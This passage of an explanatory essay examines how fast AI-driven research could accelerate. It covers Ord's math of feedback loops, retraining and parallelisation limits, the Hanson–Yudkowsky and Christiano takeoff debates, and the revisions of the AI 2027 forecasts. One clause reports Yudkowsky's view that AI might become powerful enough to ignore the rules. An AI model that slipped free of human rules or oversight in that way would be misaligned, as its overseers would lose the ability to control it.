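The argument is convincing about markets but weaker about learning. An AI that could learn a job as quickly as a capable new employee wouldn't need practice data for every job in advance. Reed replies that a laboratory couldn't develop such an AI without a varied set of real problems to test it on, and that human intelligence evolved by facing such problems. But evolution produced people who can learn chemistry and company law, even though their ancestors faced neither. A laboratory could likewise test new learning algorithms on unfamiliar games, programming languages and old scientific data. Nobody knows whether those tests would be varied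 enough. Even if they were, the AI would still need some time in each job to learn what isn't written down.

### Does skill in one field carry over?

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues suggested that a narrow acceleration could solve long-standing puzzles in mathematics while progress in messier fields remained slow. Chan and colleagues likewise think that AI could become superhuman in fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity long before it is superhuman in general.

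Solving such puzzles takes more than shallow skill, because a proof checker can reject a false step but can't supply a strategy. Still, success in mathematics is weak evidence about fields where answers can't be checked quickly, and results there are mixed. For example, experts rejected both of the original research papers that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote for Kirgis and colleagues.

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on one kind of task carries over to others. They trained copies of a model with 4 billion weights on 5,000 prompts of different kinds. One copy was trained on mathematics and received a reward for each correct final answer. Another was trained on open-ended conversation, and a reward model, a second AI trained on people's preferences, scored its replies.

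| Training | Mathematics score | Programming score | Conversation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics with checked answers | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Conversation with a reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

Training a model on mathematics problems greatly improved its programming, although the problems involved almost no programming. It also improved the model's conversation, but by less than half as much as training on conversation did. Using more problems with checkable answers didn't close the gap. A model trained on 46 times as many, from a range of subjects, scored only 30.3% in conversation.

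Practising conversation improved the models' mathematics almost as much as practising mathematics did, even though the reward model was never given correct answers. A reward model might therefore substitute for automatic checks in some fields that lack them. But this one learned from people, who may be unable to tell which of two plans is better when they understand neither. The experiment also used small models and had another AI grade the conversations, so it is only weak evidence about frontier models doing medicine or management.

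Anthropic argues that AI's "squishier" abilities have improved in the same way as the rest. On the most open-ended tasks its staff gave to Claude's coding agent, the success rate, as judged by another copy of Claude, reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic gives the example of finding out why a software upgrade was crashing training jobs. The person who assigned the task didn't know the answer, but Claude could test each possible fix. The figures are therefore good evidence that AI is getting better at vaguely specified engineering, but much weaker evidence about work where nobody can test the result.

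AI's abilities may vary widely even within software. In early 2026, one researcher at Redwood Research estimated that AI's time horizon was about 20 times as long on easily checked software tasks that needed few new ideas as on METR's tasks, after expecting it to be only four times as long. The researcher also thought that AI's judgement was improving much more slowly than its general skill as an agent, and didn't carry over well from one field to another. The estimates came partly from trying to automate real projects.

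In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explains why this matters for ordinary jobs. A biology laboratory may need someone to recognise a type of immune cell on slides it prepares in its own way. A person can learn this at work, but it isn't worth building a training programme to teach an AI the task, then another for the next laboratory. A forum reply, *I think I agree with this?*, suggests that models trained on enough varied tasks could reach an "escape velocity", after which each new task takes less and less extra training. As evidence, it cites Claude getting better at Pokémon without being trained on the game. Yin and colleagues' results support the idea that some skill carries over, but the gains in conversation levelled off instead of building up.

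### When the measure explodes but the ability doesn't

Some measures of ability can rise sharply even when the AI improves steadily. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, a standard measure in engineering. Suppose an AI does one task an hour and fails 10% of them, so it works for ten hours on average between failures. If its failure rate then falls by one percentage point every month, the mean time between failures is 20 hours after five months, 50 after eight, 100 after nine and infinite after ten. The AI has gone from 90% reliability to 100% on the same tasks, but a graph of its mean time between failures looks like an intelligence explosion.

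Ord thinks METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like this. Redwood Research expects the horizon to grow faster and faster, because an AI that notices and fixes its own mistakes can keep working on a task of any length. The horizon could grow this way without a matching rise in general ability. An AI with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task METR tests, but it might still lack creativity or need far more examples than a person to learn something new.

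A pass-or-fail test can also make steady progress look sudden. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* tested whether 12 models could reproduce a 2018 experiment in which two AI players debate which digit an image shows. Almost every attempt failed until GPT-5, but a checklist of 14 requirements showed progress from GPT-3.5 onwards. The earliest attempts were so bad that their scores barely differed even on the checklist, so some tasks that seem impossible to check may become checkable as models improve. That wouldn't help where the test itself is slow, as in a drug trial.

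Whether progress looks linear or exponential also depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the usual rating. But every 400 points multiplies a program's odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so the same progress is exponential when measured in odds.

Measuring progress in time avoids this problem. If a chess program improves as much in a month as it used to in a year, it has made a year's progress on either scale. The answer still depends on which ability is measured. Ord points out that even unlimited computing power and efficiency might not produce an AI that excels at tasks whose results nobody has a clear way to score. AI companies could therefore achieve Forethought's version of an intelligence explosion, a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year, and still have AI that is worse than people at some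 kinds of work.

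## How short can each turn of the loop become?

Even an automated laboratory with plenty of chips and high returns to research would have to build each new model before that model could help with the next one. The generation time, which is the time from one AI system to the improved one that continues the work, limits how fast progress can accelerate, but the growth equation doesn't include it.

### Why smooth equations hide the wait

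In the growth equation, every improvement speeds up research immediately. Ord compares real feedback to a microphone picking up sound from a loudspeaker. The volume rises in jumps, because each louder sound has to reach the microphone before it can be amplified again. If the two are 30 metres apart, each jump takes about a tenth of a second, so a smooth equation describes the howl well enough, but in AI development a jump can take months or years.

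Suppose an AI's ability A starts at 1, and each turn of the loop adds A² to it. After successive turns, A is 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. The continuous version of this rule is dA/dt = A², with t measured in turns. Its solution is A = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1, when the step-by-step version has finished one turn and only doubled.

The step-by-step version still grows faster than any exponential, since it multiplies ability by 2, 3, 7, 43 and 1,807 over successive turns. But if every turn takes six months, ability is finite on every date, because only a finite number of turns fit before then and each adds a finite amount. The same is true if turns get shorter but never fall below some minimum length.

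A doubling time combines the length of a turn with the size of the improvement, so it can't be used to find this limit. A loop that doubles ability every month has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it every two months. If turns stay at six months and each brings a bigger improvement than the last, the doubling time falls towards zero, but ability never becomes infinite.

### What it takes to reach infinity

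Ord's theorem gives the exact conditions. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the lengths of successive turns, and ΔA₁, ΔA₂, ΔA₃ and so on the improvements they bring. Ability becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit.

Ability passes every finite level within a finite time if and only if the turns shrink so fast that infinitely many fit into that time and the improvements add up to more than any fixed amount. If the lengths of the turns add up to infinity, only finitely many turns happen before any date. If the improvements have a finite total, even infinitely many turns can't take ability past that total.

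Even if turns shrink towards zero, they may shrink too slowly for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. If the nth turn takes 12/n months (12, 6, 4, 3 and so on), a thousand turns take about 7.5 years and a million take 14.4 years, and the total keeps growing without limit. This would happen if the nth generation of machines worked n times as fast as the first. Ord credits the roboticist Hans Moravec with noticing that such a linear speed-up isn't enough, while a quadratic one is.

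The theorem is a poor guide to which loop would change the world sooner. Two of Ord's examples show this when the first turn takes 12 months. In the first, the nth turn takes 12/n months and multiplies ability, A, by 2^A. Starting from 1, ability reaches 2,048 after 22 months and has 620 digits three months later, but it never becomes infinite. In the second, the turns shorten slightly faster, with the nth taking 12/n^1.01 months and adding only 1/n to ability. Ability becomes infinite after about a century, but after 22 months it has not even tripled. For the next few years, how long the first dozen turns take and how much each one improves ability matter far more than whether an infinite series converges.

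### Solomonoff's shrinking doublings

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff made an early calculation of how fast such a loop could run. He assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years while people do the research. Once there are as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the cost halves in two years, and the halving time keeps falling as the number of artificial scientists grows.

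How soon Solomonoff's equations reach infinity depends on spending. If a year's budget could buy machines equal to the whole human computer science community at the starting price, they reach it in 4.6 years. With a tenth of that budget they take 11.1 years, and with a hundredth 21.5. Solomonoff thought infinity was "a bit high" and that the equations would break down before reaching it. He expected the scientific community to grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years instead.

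Ord restates the argument more simply, with the same arithmetic as Yudkowsky's 1996 essay. In his version, each doubling of computing speed halves the time to the next. The doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 months and so on, so infinitely many are complete within 48 months.

Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to produce a new chip. The first four doublings finish after 24, 36, 42 and 45 months, as before. After that, speed doubles every three months. At month 48, when speed becomes infinite in the original version, computers are 32 times as fast as at the start. Their speed then keeps multiplying by 16 every year, which is extremely fast, but the growth rate no longer increases.

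Growth settles at a steady rate here because each turn multiplies computing speed by the same factor. If later turns tripled and then quadrupled computing speed, growth would keep accelerating even with three-month turns. If each turn added only a fixed amount of speed, growth would become linear.

Burtsev derives a similar limit for a loop with a fixed delay. However much research a laboratory does, the effect of an extra improvement can grow by at most a factor of R, the strength of the feedback, in each turn. If R is 1.5, the limit is 2.25-fold a year with six-month turns and about fivefold with three-month turns. A laboratory close to this limit gains little from more researchers and has to shorten the turn or strengthen the feedback.

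### Fast loops and slow loops

AI development contains several loops, and their lengths differ enormously.

| What AI improves | What has to happen before the improvement helps | Length of a turn |
|---|---|---|
| The scaffold, the program around a model | Rewriting some code and testing it | As little as seconds |
| Post-training | Training an existing model further | Usually less than a full pretraining run |
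| Pretraining | Training a new model from scratch | About three months or more |
| The process for making chips | Inventing, testing and building new machinery | Up to decades |

The shortest loops are also the most likely to run out of improvements. Ord thinks an agent that repeatedly redesigns its own scaffold could make some gains, but is very unlikely to take off while the model inside stays the same. If scaffold changes take a day each and can at most double what a given model achieves, an automated laboratory might get most of that gain in two weeks and then wait ten weeks for the next model. Its long-run pace would then depend on how often new models arrive, however quickly it could change the scaffold.

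Pretraining runs have been getting longer. Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models has grown by about 40% a year since 2020. It expects this trend to end around 2027, because a company planning a run longer than about nine months would do better to start later and use better algorithms and chips.

A simple calculation shows how this works. Suppose a company has a fixed finishing date and decides when to start. If algorithms and chips together improve at a rate g, measured as a natural logarithm per year, waiting raises the quality of the methods exponentially but leaves less time to train. The best compromise is a run that lasts 1/g years. Epoch AI's figures are threefold a year for algorithms and 1.35-fold for chips, so

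1 / (log 3 + log 1.35) ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months

This is also Epoch AI's central estimate. If software progress became ten times as fast, the same formula would give about one month. Faster research therefore gives companies a strong reason to shorten their training runs, though it doesn't guarantee that a one-month run can produce a good enough model.

### Does retraining stop the acceleration?

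Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that retraining would slow an accelerating loop but not stop it. It starts from a rough estimate that, after full automation, software must double about five times before software progress becomes twice as fast. To make the whole cycle twice as fast, a laboratory must also halve its training time. It can do this by using one more doubling of training efficiency to train an equally good model with half the computation, instead of a better model with the same amount. The pace then doubles after six software doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

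Retraining matters more when the loop is very strong. If one software doubling were enough to double the pace, retraining would raise the requirement from one doubling to two. In the example from Chan and colleagues, where the pace doubles after about 2.6 software doublings, the requirement would rise to 3.6, an increase of nearly 40%.

Forethought also built a spreadsheet model of a laboratory that has just automated its research and whose software is improving about ten times as fast as in 2025. The laboratory spends half its computing power on finding better algorithms and half on training. The results below show how many months pass before the equations reach infinity, which is useful only as a common endpoint for comparison.

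| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run took 30 days | First training run took 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

In the spreadsheet, retraining makes the process 2 to 3.5 times as long, compared with 1.2 times in the simple argument. The difference comes from how suddenly automation arrives. The simple argument assumes training runs get shorter as research speeds up, so they are already short by the time progress is ten times as fast. In the spreadsheet, research is already that fast, but the most recent training run took 30 or 100 days. Forethought concludes that an explosion in less than ten months is unlikely unless training runs already take a month or less, or AI can improve a great deal without retraining.

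Even the longer times in the table may be too short. In the spreadsheet, new training adds to what the model has already learned, but a laboratory that changed the design of its network might have to train from scratch. The 20% figure also depends on training runs continuing to get shorter, and Forethought warns that the delay could be much longer if laboratories can't divide the training among enough chips.

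A laboratory can also avoid some of the waiting. Its AI researchers can keep working on the next set of algorithms during a training run. They can also make a finished model cheaper to run, give it better tools or train it further, and use the improved version immediately. Chan and colleagues say that repeatedly improving one model might avoid the need for long training runs, but that it is unclear how far this can go. They found no direct evidence on the extent to which time-consuming steps of any kind would slow the loop.

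### How much research can happen at once?

Even an unlimited number of researchers couldn't make unlimited progress in five minutes, as Ho and Whitfill pointed out. The economist Phil Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, builds this limit into the usual model:

useful research effort = the smaller of total research effort and parallel capacity

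Parallel capacity is the amount of research a laboratory can divide up, carry out at the same time and put back together. Better tools raise it. For example, Anthropic's agent teams let more AI agents work usefully on one project.

Each turn of the loop can only become so short, because experiments contain steps that have to wait for earlier steps. In a training run, each adjustment to the weights starts from the result of the previous one, so more chips allow more runs side by side but can't remove the sequence within a run. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul et al., 2026) argues that some mathematical reasoning and physical simulation is also inherently sequential, so the AI researchers' own thinking may take time that extra copies can't save.

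A million AI researchers would also have to coordinate, because they are useful only if they can find a million different things worth doing and learn from one another's results. Copies of one model tend to share its biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. But AI researchers can share code and experiment logs instantly and don't need years of training. Replacing people with AI could therefore greatly increase how much research can be done in parallel, though this may be a one-time gain.

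A jump like that could hide the limit at first. Suppose a newly automated laboratory has 64 times as much parallel capacity as it needs. Its research effort doubles every month, while its capacity doubles every three months. The limit makes no difference for nine months. By then, effort has grown 512-fold and capacity eightfold, so the laboratory is using all its capacity, and useful effort can double only every three months.

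Whether this prevents an explosion depends on how fast capacity grows. If capacity keeps up with research effort, the usual results hold. If it grows more slowly than effort but faster than software quality, an explosion still happens, but later. If it grows just fast enough to support ordinary exponential progress, automation raises the growth rate, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

Nobody knows which case applies to AI. Trammell proposes testing this by giving larger and larger groups of agents a fixed time to speed up the training of a small model, and seeing when extra agents stop helping. The limit applies only to the number of researchers, so a laboratory can still make faster progress with the same number of parallel projects if each new model has better research taste.

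### Where the curve bends

If the turns stop getting shorter, progress continues but no longer accelerates. Progress would end only if ability reached a ceiling. The growth equation has no such ceiling, because it assumes that ideas get harder to find but never run out.

Ord lists several possible ceilings on AI capability. Even a perfect reasoner couldn't predict a chaotic system far ahead or learn every fact without experiments. Well below that level, AI could reach the limit of what silicon chips can do, of what neural networks can do with a given amount of computing, or of what the available training data can teach. It could get stuck even earlier because of weaknesses in the AI that started the process. Anyone who forecasts that an intelligence explosion will produce an all-knowing, perfectly rational machine is assuming that none of the lower ceilings holds.

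Ord thinks it plausible that an intelligence explosion would go through four phases:

1. People do the research, and ability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI does more and more of the work. Turns get shorter and growth accelerates.
3. Turns can't get any shorter, so growth continues at a fast, steady exponential rate.
4. Ability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

The curve therefore bends twice, once when turns stop getting shorter and again near the ceiling. How much progress happens before each bend depends on the shortest possible turn and the height of the ceiling. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that AI software could improve by a factor of between a million and ten quadrillion after full automation, or about 20 to 53 doublings. That equals 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace. The next table applies this range to the example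 of doublings that take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and leaves out the slowdown just below the ceiling.

| Shortest possible doubling | Total gain when acceleration ends | Growth after that | Time to a millionfold gain | Time to a ten-quadrillionfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | Acceleration continues to the ceiling | None | 4 years | 4 years |
| 1 month | 32-fold | 4,096-fold a year | 5 years | 8 years |
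| 3 months | 16-fold | 16-fold a year | 8 years | 16 years |
| 6 months | 8-fold | 4-fold a year | 12 years | 28 years |

At the original pace of one doubling every 24 months, a millionfold gain would take 40 years. If no doubling can take less than three months, only four of the 20 doublings happen while growth is accelerating, and the other 16 take three months each. Most of an intelligence explosion could therefore happen after the acceleration has ended.

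A low ceiling on software gains could also stop the process before training runs become very short. If each halving of training time comes with six software doublings, as in Forethought's estimate, a millionfold gain would shorten a 100-day run only to about ten days. A ten-quadrillionfold gain would shorten it to about five hours, if chips could divide the work that finely. In an essay on types of intelligence explosion, Forethought puts the theoretical maximum speed at about 100 times the recent pace, with effective training compute doubling roughly every day. To sustain that speed with ten-day runs, each new model would need about a thousand times the effective compute of the last one.

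Progress can be overwhelming even at a constant pace. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast and had no further effect, each year would bring a decade of progress.

The first bend would also be hard to predict. Monthly growth that rises from 10% to 20% and then 30% shows that progress is accelerating, but not how long the acceleration will last. In the example with a three-month minimum, growth is the same as in the version with no minimum until month 45. Before then, one could tell the two apart only by knowing how much shorter the next turn could be.

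## Would the rise be sudden or spread over years?

AI began to speed up AI research well before any system could do that research alone, so the rise has started gradually, but it could still end abruptly. People who expect a "fast takeoff" think AI could go from roughly human-level to far beyond it in weeks or even hours, and that one project could get far ahead of all the others. In a "slow takeoff", that change would take years, involve many companies and visibly change the world before it was complete. Most numerical forecasts fall in between, at about one to four years.

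### One breakthrough or thousands of small ones

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated this with Eliezer Yudkowsky in a series of blog posts in late 2008, later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that makes tools for improving its own tools. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what could persuade an investor that this would work. Tools have always helped people make better tools, but bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. He counted no more than three in human history that substantially changed the world economy's growth rate.

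Hanson's real example was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968, Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team was years ahead of everyone else, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson thought a few more key insights would have made little difference, because useful tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He expected the same of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares the progress he expected to the Industrial Revolution, in which many people improved many technologies over decades and each invention helped with the next.

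Yudkowsky replied that what matters is how quickly a project's output becomes an input to its own work. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team had not.

*Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008) argues that a gradual takeoff would be a strange coincidence. Technology has improved roughly exponentially while the human brains doing the research have stayed roughly the same. If the improving technology also did the research, it would be odd for progress to follow the same curve. Yudkowsky expected that either the improvements would soon stop leading to further improvements, or the AI would "go FOOM", his term for extremely rapid self-improvement. Anything in between would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate.

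One reader objected that Yudkowsky's example of feedback has no "keyhole", or narrow range of values that produces gradual growth. In dy/dt = m·y, every positive value of m gives exponential growth, and Yudkowsky hadn't estimated m. The growth equation for AI research also has many intermediate cases. Yudkowsky's better argument is that AI need not improve at a speed people would find gradual. Another reader answered that people would do the early work on AI and build its parts, so progress would at first depend on how fast people work. That has been true so far, but it would matter less after full automation.

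Yudkowsky also argued that ability might jump at a threshold. Chimpanzees share about 95% of our DNA, by his figure, but they don't build computers, so a few final changes to a mind might turn a mediocre design into a remarkable one. He called this only a light suggestion. For AI, he expected a jump when a system could do AI theory as human researchers do, well enough to rewrite the standard textbook. One reader pointed out that a threshold that high could leave years or decades of warning before AI reached it.

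### Why "slow" can still be fast

In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano made a different case for a slow takeoff. He agreed that very capable AI would transform the world quickly, but argued that before anyone builds an AI that is superb at AI research, somebody will probably build one that is slightly worse. That AI will already speed up research a little, and companies will pay for it. The acceleration will therefore start earlier and be smoother than if the first useful system were superhuman.

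Christiano thought the comparison with chimpanzees was misleading. Evolution selected chimpanzees for survival, not for science or engineering, so these abilities could appear suddenly as a side effect of other changes. AI developers try to make their systems useful at every stage, and abilities that people deliberately improve tend to grow more steadily.

Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world economic output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. At 3% growth a year, doubling takes about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, faster than the world economy has ever grown. A slow takeoff in this sense would give governments a few years to respond, but almost everything they were responding to would be changing during that time.

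Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that an almost complete invention can be almost useless. A system with 19 of the 20 insights it needs may have much less than 95% of the final system's effect. Regulation and habit could also keep progress from showing up in the economy. If AI designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, patients hardly benefit, because most of the delay comes from testing and approval. He therefore expected the world economy to keep growing at about its usual rate until very late in AI's development, perhaps until AI was powerful enough to ignore the rules.

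Economic output may be a poor test of who is right. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* calls it overrated for this purpose, and *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes how it can mislead. Suppose AI accounts for 1% of the economy and that part triples every year, while everything else grows by 3%. The whole economy then grows by 5% in the first year and by 9%, 19%, 42%, 86% and 137% in the next five. AI's output grows at a constant rate, but anyone watching only the total would see little change for two years and then a rapid acceleration.

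This example barely counts as slow under Christiano's definition, if the four-year doubling must finish before the one-year doubling begins. It would count as fast if the AI part quadrupled every year instead of tripling. The speed of AI research is a more direct measure.

### What has happened so far

Christiano was right that the acceleration would begin with AI that was useful to researchers long before it could replace them. AI was writing most of Anthropic's code while people still chose the research questions.

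METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed suggests the same, though less firmly. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR spent 11 weeks on its assessment and interviewed about 15 employees. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025. Depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, progress was between 1.1 and 2.9 times as fast as before. When it included models from other companies, the estimate fell to 1.4 times.

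None of this tests Yudkowsky's main prediction, about AI that can do all of AI research. He could also point out that the world economy is still growing by only a few per cent a year, as he expected at this stage. Christiano could answer that the takeoff he defined hasn't started yet, and someone who expects no takeoff could cite the same figure.

Hanson was right that several companies would stay close to the frontier and learn from one another. His emphasis on thousands of small insights looks less accurate. Small improvements account for much of the work, but a few general methods, applied with increasing computing power, have improved AI at many tasks at once. Yudkowsky's 2008 picture of an AI rewriting its own algorithms also differs from current practice. He later acknowledged that deep learning had become general much earlier than he had argued to Hanson.

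Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding a bet they disagreed on, but settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), Christiano put the chance of an AI winning a gold medal by 2025 below 8%, while Yudkowsky put it above 16%. In July 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold, so Christiano lost the bet.

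Christiano had said in advance that losing the bet might raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%. A loss would suggest that progress depended more on engineering effort and social factors than on steady increases in scale. But he explained that the evidence would be weak, because few people had worked on automated proofs, so a jump there would reveal little about fields where companies were already investing heavily. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) gives another reason. Five of the six problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. The medals therefore weren't clear evidence of a jump in ability, even though Christiano hadn't expected them.

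### Forecasts from 2023 and 2025

Tom Davidson's 2023 model was an early attempt to calculate the length of a takeoff from computing power. It estimates how much training compute, adjusted for better algorithms, AI would need to do 20% of human work, weighted by economic value, and how much it would need to do 100%. Investment, better chips and better algorithms move AI from the first level to the second, and AI speeds this up as it takes over research tasks. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson expected this to take about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year.

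The model's central date for full automation was in the early 2040s. That now looks late to many forecasters, some of whom expect full automation before 2030. The model also estimated that it would take three years to get from AI that could do a fifth of all human work to full automation, and this could still be right. Those three years may not have begun, because nobody has established that today's AI could do a fifth of the work.

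In 2025, Davidson and Houlden asked the narrower question of how much progress would follow once AI had fully automated AI research, with no increase in computing power. They ran many simulations with different values for the initial speed-up, the returns to research and the distance to the limits of software. In their central case, automation at first made software progress about eight times as fast. They estimated a probability of about 60% that more than three years of AI progress would then happen in less than one year, and about 20% that more than ten years would. No company has automated all its research, so this forecast is also untested.

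The best-known forecast is AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation. Its takeoff forecast estimates how long people alone would need to get from one level of AI research ability to the next, then divides that time by the speed-up from the AI available at that stage. If a step would take people four years and AI makes research ten times as fast, the step takes about five months. The assumed speed-up rises from about fivefold when AI can do all the coding to hundreds of times when AI is far better than the best human researchers, so even steps that would take people decades take a few months. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027.

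*AI 2027* describes events moving faster than some of its contributors expected. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the main author, Daniel Kokotajlo, already had a median of 2028 for the intelligence explosion when the scenario came out. Others had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. One of them suggested reading it as an 80th-percentile scenario, meaning that events would move more slowly about four times in five.

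### How AI 2027 has held up

The team has changed its forecasts several times, in both directions. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the team's previous model had, largely because the team expected AI to speed up research less before that point. Two months later, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's figures for 2025 with actual results. The measures that could be compared had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, later revised to 75%.

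*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then shortened the forecasts again in April, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) did so in August, both because of faster progress in coding agents. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) made the largest change in November.

The table uses two of the team's milestones. Coding counts as fully automated when the leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. A superhuman AI researcher exists when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

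| Date | Progress compared with AI 2027 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | – | Scenario: coding automation to superintelligence during 2027 |
| December 2025 | – | Coding automation three to five years later than in the previous model |
| February 2026 | About 65% of the pace | Takeoff from late 2027 to mid-2029 if that pace continued |
| April 2026 | – | Kokotajlo's median for coding automation moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
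| August 2026 | 70% to 90% of the pace | Medians for coding automation: November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead), January 2030 (Lifland) |
| November 2026 | AI-driven acceleration five months ahead | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 |

The August forecast came partly from a simple calculation. Let U be the coding uplift, the number of times faster that engineers work with AI. An uplift of 1 means no benefit, so Lifland and colleagues assume that U − 1, the part due to AI, doubles at regular intervals. Then

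time to full coding automation = doubling time × log₂((U needed − 1) / (U now − 1))

Kokotajlo's central values were a current uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 at full automation, and a doubling time of five months. Reaching full automation would then take 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which puts it in May 2028. With a doubling time of ten months, it would take until early 2030. The doubling time came largely from surveys of Anthropic's staff. The calculation can tolerate answers that are all too high, but it assumes that the bias stays about the same over time.

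In November, the team used METR's assessment instead. If Anthropic's progress is twice as fast as before and AI is responsible for about 80% of the speedup, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). In August, even the team's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of reaching that level by November. Lifland and colleagues then estimated in several ways when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Continuing the recent trend in research taste gave July or September 2027, and continuing the trend in reported productivity gave mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched the 1.7-fold acceleration, the median was February 2027. The median was later when they also required the acceleration to have been just 1.2-fold in May.

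All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development much. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

A surprise this large is a reason to doubt the old model and to be careful with the new measurement. If the 1.4-fold estimate, which includes other companies' models, is closer to the truth, the same calculation gives an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.3 instead of 1.7. The team wrote its update quickly, warned of possible modelling errors and couldn't establish why its earlier forecast had been wrong. In August, when the comparison covered many measures instead of one, the pace had also looked slower than in AI 2027. A takeoff in 2027 is now a serious possibility, but the forecasts have moved by years within a few months, so no particular date deserves much confidence.

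### A fast laboratory in a slow world

In their 2025 essay AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between developing AI methods, building products that use them, and adopting those products, which takes time as people and organisations change how they work. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, when they redesigned their factories to suit the motors. Hospitals, courts and banks face the same problem with AI, and they must also follow safety rules that often exist for good reason.

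Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI can learn everything it needs in a laboratory. Much useful knowledge comes from trying things in the world, and an organisation can run only a limited number of trials on its patients or customers. High scores on legal exams, for instance, are weak evidence that AI can do a lawyer's job.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong for medicine and law but weaker for AI companies. A company can adopt its own agents without a regulator's approval or a long purchasing process, and Anthropic changed how it produced most of its code in little more than a year. Their evidence is better for research that depends on judgement. Kapoor helped run the study in which experts rejected both of the AI-written papers, although the agents had done all the engineering.

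In a joint essay in late 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and members of the AI 2027 team agreed that AI would be a normal technology until someone built a strong form of AGI, and that such an AGI would not be normal if it arrived and spread in the near future. Their main remaining disagreement is whether AI will reach that point soon, and whether a rapid feedback loop inside laboratories could take it there.

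Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch AI, made a different sceptical argument in 2025. They expect AI to accelerate economic growth, possibly greatly, but mainly by doing ordinary work throughout the economy. They argue that formal research explains only a small part of past productivity growth, and that more equipment and improvements learned on the job explain much of the rest. Research jobs also require many skills. By the time AI has all of them, it should be able to do a large share of other work, so broad deployment would come before or alongside automated research.

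Research has added only modestly to growth partly because societies can't suddenly multiply their researchers. An AI company with enough chips could suddenly multiply its AI researchers, so its research could become very fast despite that record. AI companies have also automated much of their own technical work before most other industries have changed, which counts against Erdil and Barnett. But if the skills AI still lacks are the hardest ones, the last part of AI research might still not be automated until AI is broadly capable.

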